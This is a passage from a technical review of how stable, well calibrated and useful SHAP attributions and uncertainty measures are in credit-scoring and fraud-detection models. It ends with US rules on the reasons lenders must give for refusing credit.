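The model also failed their calibration test. The average gap between predicted and observed default rates was 0.117, again above a limit of 0.05. They attribute this partly to a training loss that distorts the probabilities to improve default detection, and they did not recalibrate the model.

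On 6,517 test loans, the model missed 364 defaults and wrongly predicted default for 40 other loans. Pratama and Tseng did not check whether the model's output was more sensitive for these 404 loans than for the rest, so their audit does not link instability to wrong predictions. This check would be easy to add, and 404 errors are enough to estimate a failure-detection AUROC with a standard error of roughly 0.01. Testing attributions would take more computation, because they computed SHAP values for only 100 loans, and about six of those predictions would be wrong at the overall error rate.

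The audit also calls the attributions for income unstable, because their more common sign appeared in only 53% of the 100 loans. This is weak evidence of instability, since SHAP values compare each applicant with an average over other cases. A low income should raise the predicted risk and a high income should lower it, so even a linear model with stable explanations would give a mix of signs.

### Explanation stability on German credit data

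Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a measure of explanation stability called CIES (Credibility Index via Explanation Stability). They add noise to the numerical features 20 times, recompute the SHAP values each time, and average the changes. Features that ranked higher in the original explanation get more weight. If $D$ is the average weighted change and $W$ is the weighted size of the original attribution, the score is

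$$\mathrm{CIES} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{D}{W}\right).$$

Suppose noise changes an attribution from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.3). The weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so $D$ is 0.1, $W$ is 0.333 and the score is 0.7. Multiplying both attributions by ten gives the same score, so CIES does not depend on their overall magnitude.

On the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 loan applicants, average scores for four types of tree ensemble ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 with 3% noise. These scores may be too favourable, because the noise leaves the 13 categorical features, out of 20, unchanged. The procedure also rescales the numerical features before adding noise in proportion to their values. If the rescaling sets each feature's average to zero, values close to the average get very little noise. For example, if the average income is \$50,000 and the standard deviation is \$20,000, an income of \$52,000 is rescaled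 to 0.1, and 3% of that is only \$60.

Văduva and colleagues compared the stability of each model's explanations with its predictive performance and found no systematic relationship. Among models trained on the original German data, the random forest had the most stable explanations and the lowest F1 score, which measures how well a model identifies bad credit risks. XGBoost had the least stable explanations and the highest F1 score.

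They also compared CIES with prediction stability, which is one minus the finite-change measure $S$ above. The rank correlation, averaged over the credit data and two other business datasets, was 0.72 for random forests and between 0.33 and 0.44 for the boosted-tree models. Explanation instability therefore overlaps only partly with sensitivity.

Like the audit, the study does not test whether instability is higher for wrong predictions. The comparison would be easy to add because the study has both measures for individual applicants, but the result would be imprecise. With 100 German applicants per model and accuracy between 74% and 80%, each model would make only 20 to 26 errors, and an AUROC near 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.07.

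### Finding errors without attributions

The most direct recent test of error detection in finance uses the model's uncertainty. *Semi-Supervised Bayesian GANs with Log-Signatures for Uncertainty-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) tests a network on BankSim, a simulated set of 594,643 payments, of which 7,200 are fraudulent. The method samples many versions of the network's weights and computes a fraud probability with each. The warning score is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of these probabilities. The score's AUROC for detecting wrong predictions rose from 0.873 with 2,595 labelled training payments to 0.935 with 25,946.

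These figures are high, but plain confidence may explain much of the result, and the study does not compare the score with it. The probability interval is much narrower for confident predictions, even when the logit varies by the same amount between versions of the network. If the logit varies by 1 in either direction around 0, the probability ranges from 0.27 to 0.73, a width of 0.46. If it varies by 1 around −5, the width is only 0.016. Most payments are also genuine and probably easy to classify, which raises the AUROC further.

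A financial firm could act on uncertainty by letting its classifier abstain on some cases. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) does this while limiting two error rates among the cases the classifier decides: the share of defaulters classed as safe and the share of other clients classed as defaulters. It tests the method on 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan, 22% of whom defaulted. Separate limits are useful here because a model that classed everyone as safe would be wrong only 22% of the time but would miss every default.

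*Neutralizing Structural Inequality in the Nigerian FinTech Sector* (2026) designs a review system for card-terminal payments. The system sends a payment to an analyst if the uncertainty seems to come from a poor network connection, and to a supervisor if it seems to come from the model's limited knowledge. It treats a missed fraud as ten times as costly as a human review. Under the cost rule in the section on triage, any payment with more than a 10% chance of being a missed fraud should then be reviewed, assuming the reviewer is always right.

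Research on explaining fraud predictions rarely tests the explanations. According to *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026), Zafar and Wu found that more than 80% of studies relied on predictive performance instead of measuring explanation quality.

### Do SHAP values help people check alerts?

Bank staff often check alerts, the cases a model has marked as suspicious. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP values help people tell correct alerts from false ones. One of them worked at the Dutch bank Rabobank, but the experiments used simpler tasks than fraud detection.

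In the first experiment, 102 students judged ten predictions that a person earned more than \$50,000 a year. They answered once after seeing the person's details and the model's confidence, and again after seeing the SHAP values. Accuracy was 59% before and 61% after. The difference was not significant, and a further test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more. In the second experiment, 57 people, mostly graduate students, judged predictions about school mathematics results. SHAP values again made no significant difference to accuracy.

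When groups of students from the first experiment explained their decisions afterwards, they cited the model's confidence more often than anything except the person's details. Weerts and colleagues found this worrying because confidence scores are often poorly calibrated.

The SHAP values did affect what people paid attention to. For one student in the second experiment, 11 of the 29 participants who saw SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not see them. But in the first experiment, the total of the SHAP values gave participants no new information, because they had already seen the model's confidence and its average confidence, and the total is the difference between the two.

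### Which features cause the uncertainty?

An attribution can also explain why a model is uncertain. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) presents a method, developed at the fraud-detection company Featurespace, that attributes the entropy of the class probabilities to the input features.

The method first uses a generative model to find a similar input that the classifier assigns to the same class with almost no uncertainty. It then adds up the gradient of the entropy along a path from that input to the real one, much as Integrated Gradients does for the logit. The scores sum to approximately the entropy of the prediction.

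Suppose a credit model gives an applicant a logit of 0, but would give a logit of 6 to someone with the same income and no missed payments. An ordinary attribution might give income +6 and missed payments −6, which makes them look equally important. An uncertainty attribution that uses the second person as the baseline assigns all of the increase in entropy, from 0.02 to 0.69, to missed payments and none to income. A reviewer would then know to check the payment record first.

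Attributing a prediction's entropy to its input features could help a reviewer with a case the system has already flagged, but it is unlikely to improve the flagging. The attributions sum to approximately the entropy, which with two classes ranks predictions exactly as confidence does, so a confident error has almost no entropy to attribute. Perez and colleagues tested the method on images of digits, clothing and faces. It needs a model with useful gradients, so tree-based credit models would require a different version.

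### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that lenders must disclose the principal reasons and that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list refusal notices among the core changes in the April 2026 revision of these rules.

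Under one method that the commentary accepts, the lender chooses the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average. This ranks factors by contribution, but the notice does not have to list them in order or say how much each one contributed. Two applicants can therefore receive identical notices even if every factor counted ten times as much against one of them. A lender that wants to use attribution magnitude for internal review has to store it separately.

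Accurate attributions can also leave out something that influenced the decision. In Pratama and Tseng's model, an earlier default ranked 16th of 17 inputs because the loan grade already reflected it. A notice based on the top attributions would mention the grade but not the default.

Turning attributions into sentences can introduce further mistakes. Pratama and Tseng used a small language model to explain a predicted default probability of 94% for an applicant who earned \$92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount. The explanation listed the applicant's age, income and loan purpose as raising the risk, although all three lowered it according to the attributions. It also omitted the size of the loan, which had by far the largest attribution.
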